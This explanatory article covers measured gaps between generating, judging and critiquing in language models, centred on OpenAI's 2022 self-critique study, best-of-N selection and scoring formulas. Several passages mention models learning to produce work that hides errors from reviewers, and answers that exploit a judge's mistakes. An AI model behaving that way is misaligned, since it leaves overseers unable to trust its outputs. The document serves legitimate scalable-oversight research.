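# Measured generation, discrimination and critique gaps in language models

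## What do generating, judging and critiquing mean, and why compare them?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It can generate an answer to a question, judge whether an existing answer is good, or critique an existing answer by writing down what is wrong with it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, put all three abilities on one scale and called the differences between them "generator-discriminator-critique gaps". Many studies have since measured one or other of these gaps, and they disagree even on which ability is stronger.

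### One sum, three tasks

The test problems in the OpenAI paper include adding two six-digit numbers, such as 505579 + 900050. The right answer is 1405629. Suppose a model writes 1505629.

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating (G) | a question | an answer | "1505629" |
| Judging (D) | a question and an answer | a verdict | "Wrong" |
| Critiquing (C) | a question and an answer | a statement of what is wrong | "The sixth digit from the right should be 4" |

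The D stands for "discriminator", the paper's word for a model that tells good answers from bad.

A critique lets a person check a verdict without redoing the whole sum, because it points to one column: 5 plus 9 makes 14, nothing carries over from the column before, so the digit is indeed 4. But a critique can be wrong even when the verdict is right. "The last digit should be 8" is a bad critique of an answer that really is wrong, so critiques need to be marked separately from verdicts. For this reason, *Critique-RL* (2025), which presents a method for training critics, treats judging and critiquing as separate skills. It also notes that many methods that prompt a model for critiques take the verdict from an answer key, so the model only has to supply useful advice.

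Most questions people ask have less clear-cut answers than arithmetic problems. In another of the OpenAI examples, the task is to summarise the setting of a short story, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The critique is a single sentence pointing out that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader who skimmed the ending would have accepted the summary, and that sentence is enough to send them back to the right line.

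### How a model produces an answer, and how people mark it

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to lecture slides from Stanford, a model computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, then draws one token according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has written the leading 1 of the sum and gives the digit 4 a probability of 70% and the digit 5 a probability of 25%, roughly 25 of 100 attempts at the sum will start with 15. A model's ability on a single question is therefore how often it answers correctly, and one try is weak evidence of that.

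A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token; higher values make its answers more varied. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, set temperature to 0.7 to have a model produce several different answers, and to 0 to have it choose one of them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its outputs come to resemble them. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on all the tasks together, using examples written by people. They wanted the same model to do every task because, if a better model judged than generated, judging would look easier just because of the difference between the models. Jiang and colleagues avoided the same problem with less work by taking ready-made models and changing only the prompt, asking first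 for answers and then for a choice between them.

These comparisons also need a standard for deciding who is right, which researchers call the ground truth. For the sum, it is a short program that can check the critique as well as the answer. For an exam question it is usually an answer key, and for a summary it is the opinion of human raters, which is much less reliable. In the OpenAI work, raters who compared two summaries agreed only about 75% of the time, and errors in such ratings affect any gap measured against them.

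Best-of-N selection connects judging to generating. The model produces N answers to one question, a judge scores each, and the procedure returns the answer with the highest score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape a model after its first training, gives an example in which four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2; the first one wins. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model itself unchanged. (Developers can go a step further and fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a procedure that goes by the name of rejection sampling.)

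If a model gets a certain question right half the time, four tries will include at least one right answer in 15 cases out of 16. A perfect judge choosing among the four would therefore raise accuracy on that question from 50% to about 94%, while a judge that picks blindly would leave it at 50%. How far a real judge raises accuracy within that range measures how well it judges, in the same units as the quality of the answers.

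Generating more samples does not make up for a poor judge. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that a larger number of samples, N, makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the correct answer still has to be identified. A review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that a larger N can even do harm, because it gives the procedure more chances to find an answer that exploits the judge's mistakes.

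*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Even with 4,096 answers to choose from, this judge achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have. The paper's broader claim that a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge" is stronger than the simulation warrants, because half of an improvement that grows with the number of answers also keeps growing. The claim relies instead on 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which hard optimisation against a fixed judge first raised true quality and then lowered it.

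### Reading the sign of a gap

Each gap has a two-letter name, and its value is the score for the second letter minus the score for the first.

| Gap | Subtraction | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| GD | judging − generating | Selecting answers with the model's own verdicts improves on a random answer |
| GC | critiquing − generating | Selecting answers by the flaws the model can point out improves on a random answer |
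| CD | judging − critiquing | The model's verdicts are better than its explanations |

If a model's answers score 60 points on average, 70 when its verdicts are used to select among them and 66 when its critiques are used instead, the GD gap is +10, the GC gap +6 and the CD gap +4. The GD gap is always the sum of the other two. A negative GD gap would be strange but possible. It would mean that the answers selected by the model's verdicts score worse on average than answers picked at random.

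Other papers may order the letters differently. Jiang and colleagues' DG-DIFF, for example, is judging minus generating, the same subtraction as the GD gap.

The terms for judging vary far more. The OpenAI paper uses "discrimination" and also "critiqueability", meaning whether an answer contains any flaw. Other papers write verification, validation or evaluation, and call the model that does it a discriminator, a verifier or a judge. "Judging" and "judge" are the plainest of these words and cover all of them. The tasks differ too, which the vocabulary tends to hide. In the OpenAI paper the model gives a yes or no on a single answer, while Jiang and colleagues ask it to pick the best of several. Picking requires only a ranking, but a yes or no also requires a sensible threshold, so a model that ranks well can still say yes to nearly everything.

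The phrase "generation–verification gap", or GV-gap, needs the most care. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observe in *The Future of Facts* that authors apply it to recalling facts, reasoning, writing code and matters of taste, without a shared vocabulary for telling these apart. In its narrowest sense, it means the gain in accuracy from using a judge's scores to filter or reweight a model's answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* instead uses "verification gap" to mean the shortage, outside fields like formal proof and running code, of checkers that are accurate, cheap to run and hard to fool.

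### Two intuitions that pull in opposite directions

Checking an answer often looks easier than producing one. In 3-SAT, another of the OpenAI test problems, the task is to find a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of small conditions. Finding one may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set only means reading down the list, and a single failed condition is a complete critique. Computer scientists generalize this idea by calling the problems that a computer can solve quickly P and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most of them expect NP to be the larger class, though nobody has proved it.

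Davidson and colleagues add an argument based on how language models produce text. Answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" takes a choice between two tokens, while answering "What is the capital of France?" takes a sequence drawn from the entire vocabulary, and each further token is another chance to go wrong. Psychologists have long known that people, similarly, find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. The literature mostly agrees that judging is easier than generating; *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the advantage of verifying over generating as the recurring finding and as the premise of best-of-N systems.

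The opposite intuition is that a model able to detect a flaw should not have produced it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask of any model that can supposedly correct itself, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" They suggest that if the model was trained well and the prompt is well written, the first answer is already the model's best. A request to review that answer lengthens the prompt without adding new information, and may lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

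That argument assumes that the model could use whatever reveals the flaw equally well while writing. This is doubtful because answers are sampled. In the sum, an unlucky draw can produce a 5 even when the model gives the 4 a much higher probability, and the model may well catch the error when it rereads the finished answer. Saunders and colleagues similarly describe the GD gap as partly a matter of computing effort, since the gap can close if the model samples many answers and discards those it judges to be bad. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, can do some of this checking along the way, so part of their judging already counts as generating.

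The first intuition also has exceptions. Checking the sum without a critique means, more or less, doing the sum again. Similarly, the OpenAI team expected perhaps no gap for computing a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data, but a large gap for the reverse task of finding data with a given hash. They also conceded that judging a proposal for a question such as how to solve climate change raises economic questions that may be no simpler than the original.

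Critiquing can be easier or harder than generating. Finding fault with a story's plot is easier than writing a good story, which suggests a positive GC gap. But a person may know how to smile for a camera and be unable to say why somebody else's smile looks false. Judging can also be easier than critiquing. People tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat photo does not show a dog. All three examples come from Saunders and colleagues, who expected the CD gap to be zero or positive in theory and had no firm expectation about the GC gap.

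### Why anyone measures this

Developers train models on judgments. In the standard recipe described in Lambert's online RLHF Book, they first teach a model the question-and-answer format, then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a "reward model" to predict them, and finally adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model acts as a judge, though for mathematics and code an answer key or a program can often replace it. In either case, the language model learns from the judgments, so it picks up bad behavior when they are wrong. Measuring the GD gap is an inexpensive way to check a judge before a training run, because best-of-N selection shows whether the judge's scores lead to better answers.

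People supply many of the verdicts, and they miss things. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. Models trained on such verdicts may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors that reviewers fail to notice. *DeepCritic* (2025) also argues that as models improve, human feedback becomes too expensive and difficult to collect. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight, and one proposed solution is to use models to help with the judging.

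A model's verdict is little help to a supervisor who cannot check it, whereas a critique names a flaw the supervisor can look for. In OpenAI's experiment, people reviewing summaries that contained a deliberately hidden flaw found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read critiques written by a model. The comparison group had no help, so the experiment does not show how much a plain "this summary is flawed" would have helped. But a verdict carries very little information. Saunders and colleagues note that a person comparing two answers typically spends several minutes to produce a single bit.

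They also describe a case, which they label highly speculative, where critiques could catch problems that verdicts miss. If no programmer has yet discovered a common kind of security hole, people who label code as safe or unsafe will never mark it, and a judge trained on their labels will learn to let it through. A critic trained to make points that a person can confirm might still describe the hole, and the person would then recognise the problem. This works only as far as the model can describe the flaw in words that somebody can check. When it can tell that an answer is bad but cannot show why, the supervisor again has to take its word, and the CD gap is an attempt to measure how much is lost that way.

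## How did the first study measure all three abilities, and what did it find?

In 2022, seven OpenAI researchers wanted a model that helps people find faults in text, and they needed to know whether it would point out every fault it could detect. They therefore scored answering, judging and critiquing on one scale. Their models were of the same kind as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and are long out of date, though the paper's definitions are less dated.

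### Summaries of one aspect of a text

Most of the work used topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage. A typical question is "Summarize the tension in the story". Labellers, who were contractors OpenAI paid by the hour, wrote one to eight questions for each passage and answered them. They produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries, covering over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They usually also asked about a topic that the passage did not cover, where the right response is an empty answer.

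Summaries have no answer key, so labellers' opinions were used instead. A labeller read a model's summary, rated it from 1 to 7 and listed its flaws, marking each as minor, medium, major or critical. Each grade was about twice as bad as the one before. Any rating below 7 required at least one critique, and a summary without critiques counted as perfect. The model learned to critique from the listed flaws, and to judge summaries from whether any flaws were listed. If a labeller overlooked a summary's only flaw, the summary went into the data as perfect.

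### One model for every task

The team collected its data in rounds. Labellers wrote summaries, and the team trained a model on them. Labellers then judged, criticised and improved that model's summaries, and the team trained a new model on all the data so far. Finally, labellers marked whether each critique the model wrote was valid and helpful. The model learned from these marks to judge critiques as well as answers, an ability the paper calls "helpfulness".

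The final training data for summarisation held 6,235 summaries, 31,279 verdicts on summaries, 15,277 critiques and 41,724 verdicts on critiques. There were about twice as many examples of judging summaries as of critiquing them, but a verdict is one word and a critique is a sentence or more, so the counts alone don't show which ability the model practised more.

Joint training meant that the judge was not simply a stronger model than the generator. It also led Saunders and colleagues to expect that if the model could recognise a mistake in one role, it could also handle that mistake in the others.

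The format of the examples brought judging and critiquing even closer together. The model reads the passage, the question and the answer, and then a line that asks whether there are any critiques and, if so, to write one. Its next word is "Yes" or "No", and after a "Yes" comes the critique. For a verdict, the team skipped the sampling and read the probabilities of the two words directly:

critiqueability score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

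If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. To get a critique, the team filled in the "Yes" itself, which forced the model to find fault even with a perfect answer.

The team ran all of these experiments on five models of different strength. The models had been trained on different collections of text, so parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, was a poor guide to how they compared. The team instead ranked them by their prediction error after fine-tuning. In the paper, a "larger" model is one with a lower error.

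### Four tasks that a program can mark

The team also used four artificial tasks, among them the six-digit sums and 3-SAT, in which a short program marks both answers and critiques.

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as a valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit, with its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition on a list | A condition that the values fail |
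| Alphabetising | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage, taken from school-style reading exams | A question with a wrong answer, with the right one |

The team picked tasks where checking a critique is easier than solving the problem. It also adjusted the difficulty, for example by changing the number of digits, so that most of the models could solve some problems but not all.

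Each model learned from 100,000 solved problems, then from 100,000 verdicts, half of them on wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of those wrong answers. The model wrote the answers itself after its initial training, so each of the five learned to judge and critique its own kind of mistake. For the summaries, however, all five learned from the same data. The programmed tasks also had no round in which the model learned to judge critiques, which is relevant to the team's later attempt to explain some odd results.

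### Three abilities on one scale

The definitions turn every ability into the quality of an answer:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality after best-of-2 selection by the model's own verdicts. The model writes two answers, and the procedure keeps the one with the lower critiqueability score.
- C is the average quality after best-of-2 selection by critiques. The model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person or a program decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the procedure keeps the answer with the lesser flaw. An invalid critique counts as no flaw at all.

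Suppose the model has answered 505579 + 900050 with both 1405629, which is correct, and 1505629, which is wrong. If their critiqueability scores are 0.2 and 0.7, D keeps the correct answer because its score is lower. For C, the model must criticise both answers. It might write that the third digit from the right should be 7 in the correct answer and that the sixth digit from the right should be 4 in the wrong one. The program rejects the first criticism and confirms the second, so C also keeps the correct answer.

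Counting correct verdicts would have been simpler, but the count depends on how many answers contain flaws. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. A judge that called every summary flawed, without reading any, would therefore be right more than 85% of the time about the weakest model and less than 70% of the time about the strongest. Asking the judge to choose between two answers to the same question removes any credit for this strategy. It also removes any credit for recognising that a question is hard, since that doesn't help the judge decide which answer is better.

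The team measured the quality of the selected answers in three ways. Labellers rated the answers from 1 to 7. The team also counted the share of answers that drew no critique, which for the programmed tasks is the same as accuracy. The third measure was the win rate against an ordinary answer from the same model. This sets G at 50% by definition, which gives models of any strength the same baseline.

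A best-of-2 win rate also has a ceiling of 75%, because the ordinary answer is one of the two candidates. A perfect judge picks the ordinary answer half the time, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The rest of the time it picks the other answer, which is better and wins. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. For N answers the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N), or 87.5% for four. The ceiling is lower still if labellers rate two different summaries as equally good. If the chosen answer were compared with a new third answer instead, a perfect judge would win only two-thirds of the time, so win rates from studies with different set-ups are hard to compare.

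When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate follows from accuracy:

win rate = (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy of the generator) / 2

If a model is right half the time, a perfect judge that picks the better of two answers raises accuracy to 75%, which makes the win rate 62.5%, the highest possible on such a task. If the model is right one time in ten, a perfect judge can raise accuracy only to 19% and the win rate to 54.5%. If the model is never right, the judge has no correct answer to pick. For the programmed tasks, the team therefore plotted a perfect judge's score next to the measured results.

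### Which gaps appeared

Models were better at judging and critiquing answers than at generating them. The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all, which makes a gap mathematically impossible. A model's judgments of its own answers therefore contained information about their quality, as did its critiques once someone had checked them.

The gap between judging and critiquing (the CD gap) depended on the task. It was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, where the model's verdicts selected better answers than its critiques did, and negative for addition and RACE. The paper's appendix also lists alphabetising as negative, which would make the gap negative on three of the four programmed tasks.

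In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that the models were better at discriminating than at critiquing, and that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. The announcement was about summaries, and both statements fit the results on that task, but it omitted the negative gaps on the programmed tasks.

The gaps also did not change in a consistent direction as models grew. For summaries, the GD and GC gaps may have widened slightly while the CD gap stayed about the same. On most of the programmed tasks the CD gap may have fallen, so critiquing may have improved relative to judging. On RACE the CD gap rose. Critiques there already selected answers nearly as well as a perfect judge would, so presumably only the verdicts had much room to improve. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether the CD gap can close in general.

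### Better critics of harder answers

Critiquing can improve while the CD gap stays constant. On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though their summaries had fewer flaws and the remaining ones were harder to find.

To separate these two effects, the researchers had models of every size critique summaries from models of every size. Stronger models' summaries were harder to critique, even among those in which a labeller had found a flaw. But as models got stronger, their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to critique, so they still got better at critiquing their own work. Their judging improved at about the same pace, so the gap between judging and critiquing did not close.

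The trend was less regular on the programmed tasks, and the team saw no strong reason to think that models fundamentally get better at self-critiquing as they get larger. The summarisation data also contained more critiques of strong models' outputs than of weak models' outputs, which may have helped the strong models a little. Even the best model's critiques were helpful substantially less often than human critiques.

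The team also tested whether critiques help the model improve its answers. The model revised a summary once with a critique and once without. Critiques helped only when the model wrote several and the team gave it the one with the highest helpfulness score. Small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique. Even for large models, critiques may not have been worth the effort, because spending similar effort on writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one looked at least as good.

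### How a critic can beat a judge

Negative CD gaps arise mostly because C is defined to include a check by a person or a program, while D relies on the model's verdict alone. Without this difference the gaps would be puzzling, since a model that can say what is wrong with an answer should also be able to say that something is wrong.

Suppose the model is unsure about both of the earlier sums. It gives each answer a 30% chance of being wrong and suspects one particular digit in each. For D, it has no basis for choosing between the answers and has to pick at random. For C, it states both suspicions, the program confirms one and rejects the other, and the procedure keeps the right answer. C gives a better result here because the program checks the model's two guesses, although the model knows no more than it did for D.

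How much this helps depends on how many critiques are possible, and a summary can be bad in far more ways than a RACE answer. RACE has two questions with four options each, so only six critiques of an answer are possible, because the answer to either question could be wrong and any of the three other options could be right. If one question is answered wrongly, a random guess has a one in six chance of being the valid critique.

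Saunders and colleagues call this a search effect and expected it to be small for very strong models. Checking a critique is easier than finding one, so a strong model should learn to predict the result of the check, which would then add no information. They regarded any remaining advantage as a real benefit of having a person involved. For the summaries, the search effect would narrow the gap they found, so it can't explain why checked critiques selected worse summaries than unchecked verdicts did. A fairer comparison might have shown a wider gap.

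Two other mechanisms could make C larger than D. Writing a critique may help the model recognise a flaw, just as working through a problem in steps helps it solve one. Writing a critique also takes more computation than giving a one-word verdict, and the extra computation alone may raise C.

The team proposed a variant, C_m, that replaces the human check with the model's own helpfulness score. They suspected that C_m would fall below D on the tasks with negative gaps. But the models had never learned to judge critiques on those tasks, and the team did not pursue the question. The paper therefore leaves open how much of each negative gap is due to the human check and how much to the model.

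### More critiques and more answers

On summaries, where the models had learned to judge critiques, the team compared several versions of C.

| Version | Critiques behind each choice | Who weighs them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One | A person | Below D |
| C_8 | The best of eight by the model's helpfulness score | A person | Better than C |
| C_h8 | All eight | A person, who goes by the most serious valid one | Better than C_8, but apparently still below D |
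| C_m | One | The model's helpfulness score | About level with C |
| C_m8 | The best of eight by that score | The same score | No clear gain over C_m, except perhaps in large models |

The difference between C and C_h8 suggests that part of the CD gap came from stopping after one critique. A model may mention a trivial flaw on one attempt and a serious one on the next, so a person who reads eight attempts is more likely to see the serious one. Even eight critiques seemed to do worse than a one-word verdict, which is the best evidence in the paper that the gap on summaries was not only due to bad luck in sampling.

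The team also varied the number of answers, N, that the procedure chooses from. The gain from selection seemed to grow slightly with model size when verdicts guided the choice, but not when critiques did. Best-of-4 consistently beat best-of-2, but best-of-8 may have done worse than best-of-4. This may be because a large N can do harm when the judge is unreliable, since the procedure treats a bad answer as flawless if the critic finds no fault in it.

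That explanation fits the data, but the paper's error bars show one standard error on each side, so differences of this size could easily be noise. Saunders and colleagues took the results as a sign that their critique models were not robust judges.

### A test with planted flaws

In one experiment, the better summary in each pair was known without asking labellers to judge, because they had written one version honestly and the other with a flaw meant to be severe and hard to spot. The team's largest model had to pick the honest version, either by comparing critiqueability scores or by writing several critiques of each version and comparing each version's highest helpfulness score.

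The second method improved with more critiques, but it never matched the plain verdict and seemed to level off below it. The team wanted to learn whether a simple form of debate would work, in which a model's answer counts as good unless another model produces a helpful critique of it. For summaries, the result suggested that training on direct verdicts would work better.

One reason may be that a helpful critique need not be an important one. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli soldiers came to take away the father of a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. The misleading summary says that they came for her mother, and the model's critique of this error has a helpfulness score of 0.74. The honest summary leaves out that Yafa ran upstairs to fetch her father's gloves, and the critique of this omission scores 0.77. A choice based on these two scores alone would favor the misleading summary,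 because its critique scored lower.

In the main experiment, people graded the severity of each flaw, so that a minor flaw about forgotten gloves would not outweigh a serious one about the wrong parent. No model had learned to grade severity, and the team expected that one trained to do so would do better. They also pointed out that debate is not meant for tasks like this one, because people can judge summaries fairly well without help.

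### How far to trust the numbers

The largest caveat is that the summarisation judge was trained and evaluated on the opinions of labellers, who missed many flaws when working alone. Unassisted labellers found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, while those who saw eight model-written critiques found a flaw in 78% and gave lower ratings. The additional critiques were not mostly spurious, since the people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones.

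So perhaps a quarter of the summaries passed as perfect only because nobody had pointed out their flaws, although some of the added critiques were nit-picking. Random oversights mostly add noise to the results. Systematic ones are worse, because the judge learns to miss the same flaws as the labellers and then scores higher for agreeing with them. A judge can also pick up habits unrelated to flaws, such as a labeller's writing style, and the team gave this as a reason to expect wider CD gaps on realistic tasks than on programmed ones. Saunders and colleagues add that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. The programmed tasks don't have these problems, and the CD gap was mostly negative on them.

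The training method also limits what the results show. The models learned by imitating examples from people, without reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens those that score highly. Reinforcement learning was already improving models on similar tasks at the time. A model that only imitates is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written, so the measured C is weak evidence of how well a critic could do with stronger training. Reinforcement learning could also make answers harder to criticise. The team did not know whether larger models would still be better at critiquing themselves if reinforcement learning were used to train both the answers and the critiques.

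The summaries were also easy to check, taking people about ten minutes at most. This left little for a critic to add, and positive results might not carry over to harder work. The method did not address flaws that a model cannot put into words, or subjective questions where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Few others could have repeated the study at the time, because it needed large models, a lot of human labour and several rounds of training.

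In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, later called the measured gap between judging and critiquing "surprisingly small". He reported that the team had since struggled to produce a clean example of the problem, either in toy tasks or in a code dataset built for the purpose. The announcement, by contrast, had presented the gap as bad news and made reducing it a priority.

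In episode 24 of the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023), Leike described another way to measure the gap between judging and critiquing. A person or a model inserts a subtle flaw into a good answer. The model being tested then learns to tell the two versions apart, and its accuracy is its judging score. Its critiquing score is how often its critique mentions the planted flaw. Nobody has to rate any answers, so the method can work on tasks that people can't grade.

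It loses the common scale, however. A judge that guesses between two versions is right half the time, while a critic that guesses will almost never name the planted flaw, so the difference between the two scores exaggerates the gap. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that the judge might learn what looks like a flaw instead of what is one. Leike replied that a person can look up why the altered version is worse and confirm the reason, which is easier than finding the flaw, but he conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for the result.

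## How can generating and judging be scored on one scale?

Percent-correct scores for generating and judging are less comparable than they look, because a model that guesses gets almost no six-digit sums right but about half of all yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers have found several ways to account for this, but their measures can give different results for the same model, even on which ability is stronger.

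As an example, two hypothetical models each answer questions and then accept or reject their own answers. In the formulas, p is the chance that an answer is right, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers the model accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| Out of 100 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 90 |
| Right and accepted | 54 (TPR 0.90) | 85.5 (TPR 0.95) |
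| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 (FPR 0.50) | 7 (FPR 0.70) |

### Judging accuracy minus answering accuracy

The simplest measure subtracts the share of right answers from the share of right verdicts.

judging accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Model A gives 54 + 20 = 74 right verdicts, 14 more than its 60 right answers. Model B gives 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 right verdicts, 1.5 fewer than its 90 right answers, so on this measure it generates better than it judges.

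The difference equals the number of wrong answers rejected minus the number of right answers rejected. Model A rejects 20 wrong answers and 6 right ones, while Model B rejects 3 wrong and 4.5 right. Model B's verdicts are still informative, since 40% of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with 10% of all its answers. But it makes so few errors that a judge has few to catch.

A judge that accepts everything scores the same as the generator's accuracy, which is 60% for Model A and 90% for Model B. A gap of zero therefore means that the judge is no more accurate than one that accepts everything. For weak generators, the gap can overstate the judge's ability, because a judge that rejects everything scores higher than the generator, as it would have with the OpenAI summaries. If a model is right one time in ten, rejecting everything scores 90%, a gap of 80 points.

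Davidson and colleagues use this subtraction for a model's verdicts on its own answers. For answers that a user proposes, they also subtract the accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict, so if one proposal in ten is wrong, a judge has to beat 90% to earn any credit. This removes the reward for rejecting every proposal. But when half the proposals are wrong, even a perfect judge has a corrected score of only 50 points, which is hard to compare with an answering accuracy that can reach 100.

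In their experiments they report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Model A scores 70% and Model B scores 62.5%. Subtracting each model's answering accuracy gives +10 and −27.5 points. Model B's small deficit becomes a large one only because the test contains a higher proportion of wrong answers than the model itself would produce. The kind of wrong answer also matters. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

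### Choosing between two answers

Best-of-2 selection, which Saunders and colleagues used, avoids these problems by measuring judging in right answers. Suppose a model writes two independent answers, the judge says yes or no to each, and the procedure keeps the accepted one, or picks at random if the verdicts are the same. The judge can only make a difference when one answer is right and the other wrong. Four things can then happen:

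| Verdict on the right answer | Verdict on the wrong answer | Probability | For Model A | Chance of keeping the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | TPR × (1 − FPR) | 0.45 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | TPR × FPR | 0.45 | ½ |
| No | No | (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR) | 0.05 | ½ |
| No | Yes | (1 − TPR) × FPR | 0.05 | 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities by the last column and adding them up gives ½ + (TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.70 for Model A. A random choice would succeed half the time, so the judge adds (TPR − FPR)/2 on each mixed pair. Mixed pairs come up with probability 2p(1 − p), and the product of the two is the gain in accuracy:

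best-of-2 gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

Model A gains 0.24 × 0.40 = 9.6 points and Model B gains 0.09 × 0.25 = 2.25 points. Both gains are positive, although the first measure was negative for Model B. On the win-rate scale that Saunders and colleagues used, these gains correspond to 54.8% and 51.1%.

The headroom, p(1 − p), is the gain from a perfect judge, which is 24 points for Model A and 9 for Model B. The other factor, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J and is the share of the headroom that the real judge captures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for evaluating language models as judges because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right. J is negative, and so is the best-of-2 gain, only if the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

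More attempts help up to a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a procedure that picks at random among the accepted answers out of N and counts as a failure if there are none:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of answers that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the procedure picks an answer at random when the judge rejects all of them, instead of counting a failure, the formula for N = 2 reduces to the gain above. Model A's accuracy then rises from 60% to 69.6% with two attempts and 72.7% with four, but it can never exceed 73.0%, because 27% of the answers its judge accepts are wrong. With a perfect judge, it would reach 97.4% with four attempts. If the judge gives graded scores and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring answer, the limit is instead the accuracy of the answers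 with the top scores, which may be higher or lower than that of accepted answers overall.

Jiang and colleagues' DG-DIFF uses the same idea with a judge that sees all the candidates side by side:

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

Jiang and colleagues have a model write several answers to a question. S_gen is the average score of an answer picked at random, and S_disc is the average score of the answer the model picks as best. Both scores come from the same answers, so they have the same possible range. DG-DIFF is S_disc minus S_gen. For two answers that are each right with probability p and otherwise wrong, it equals p(1 − p)(2q − 1), where q is the chance that the model picks the right answer when one is right and the other is wrong. Model A's yes-or-no judge does as well as a model that picks correctly from such pairs 70% of the time (q = 0.70).

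One rule in DG-DIFF slightly favours generating. Jiang and colleagues give any unreadable choice the score of the worst candidate, though usually fewer than 5% of choices were unreadable. They require the candidates to be the model's own answers because a model trying to improve its own work may not have written a right answer. Earlier work by West and colleagues instead asked models to find the reference answer among distractors.

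### Questions with no headroom

If a model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, p(1 − p) is zero for every question. Its two answers to a question are then both right or both wrong, so even a perfect judge can't improve the result. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Mind the Gap* about sampling at temperature zero, where a model gives only one answer.

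For this reason, putting an average accuracy into the formula can give the wrong gain. Suppose Model A's 60% accuracy came from 60 questions it always answers correctly and 40 it always gets wrong. Its judging accuracy would still be 74%, but its best-of-2 gain would fall from 9.6 points to zero. The correct method is to calculate the gain on each question and then average the results. Because p differs between questions, the headroom is always smaller than the value calculated from average accuracy.

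Real models are somewhere in between. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer on 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

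Pooling can also inflate the judge's score by giving it credit for recognising which questions are hard. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Iyengar found that a right answer outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, and 75% of the time when they came from the same task. That difference is modest, but it could be larger on other benchmarks.

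### Filtering out rejected answers

A judge can also act as a filter. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider a model that keeps answering until the judge accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy approaches the judge's precision, so they define:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the generator

For Model A the precision is 54/74, or 73.0%, and the verifier gain is 13.0 points. For Model B it is 85.5/92.5, or 92.4%, and the gain is 2.4 points. Substituting the definition of precision gives

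verifier gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / s

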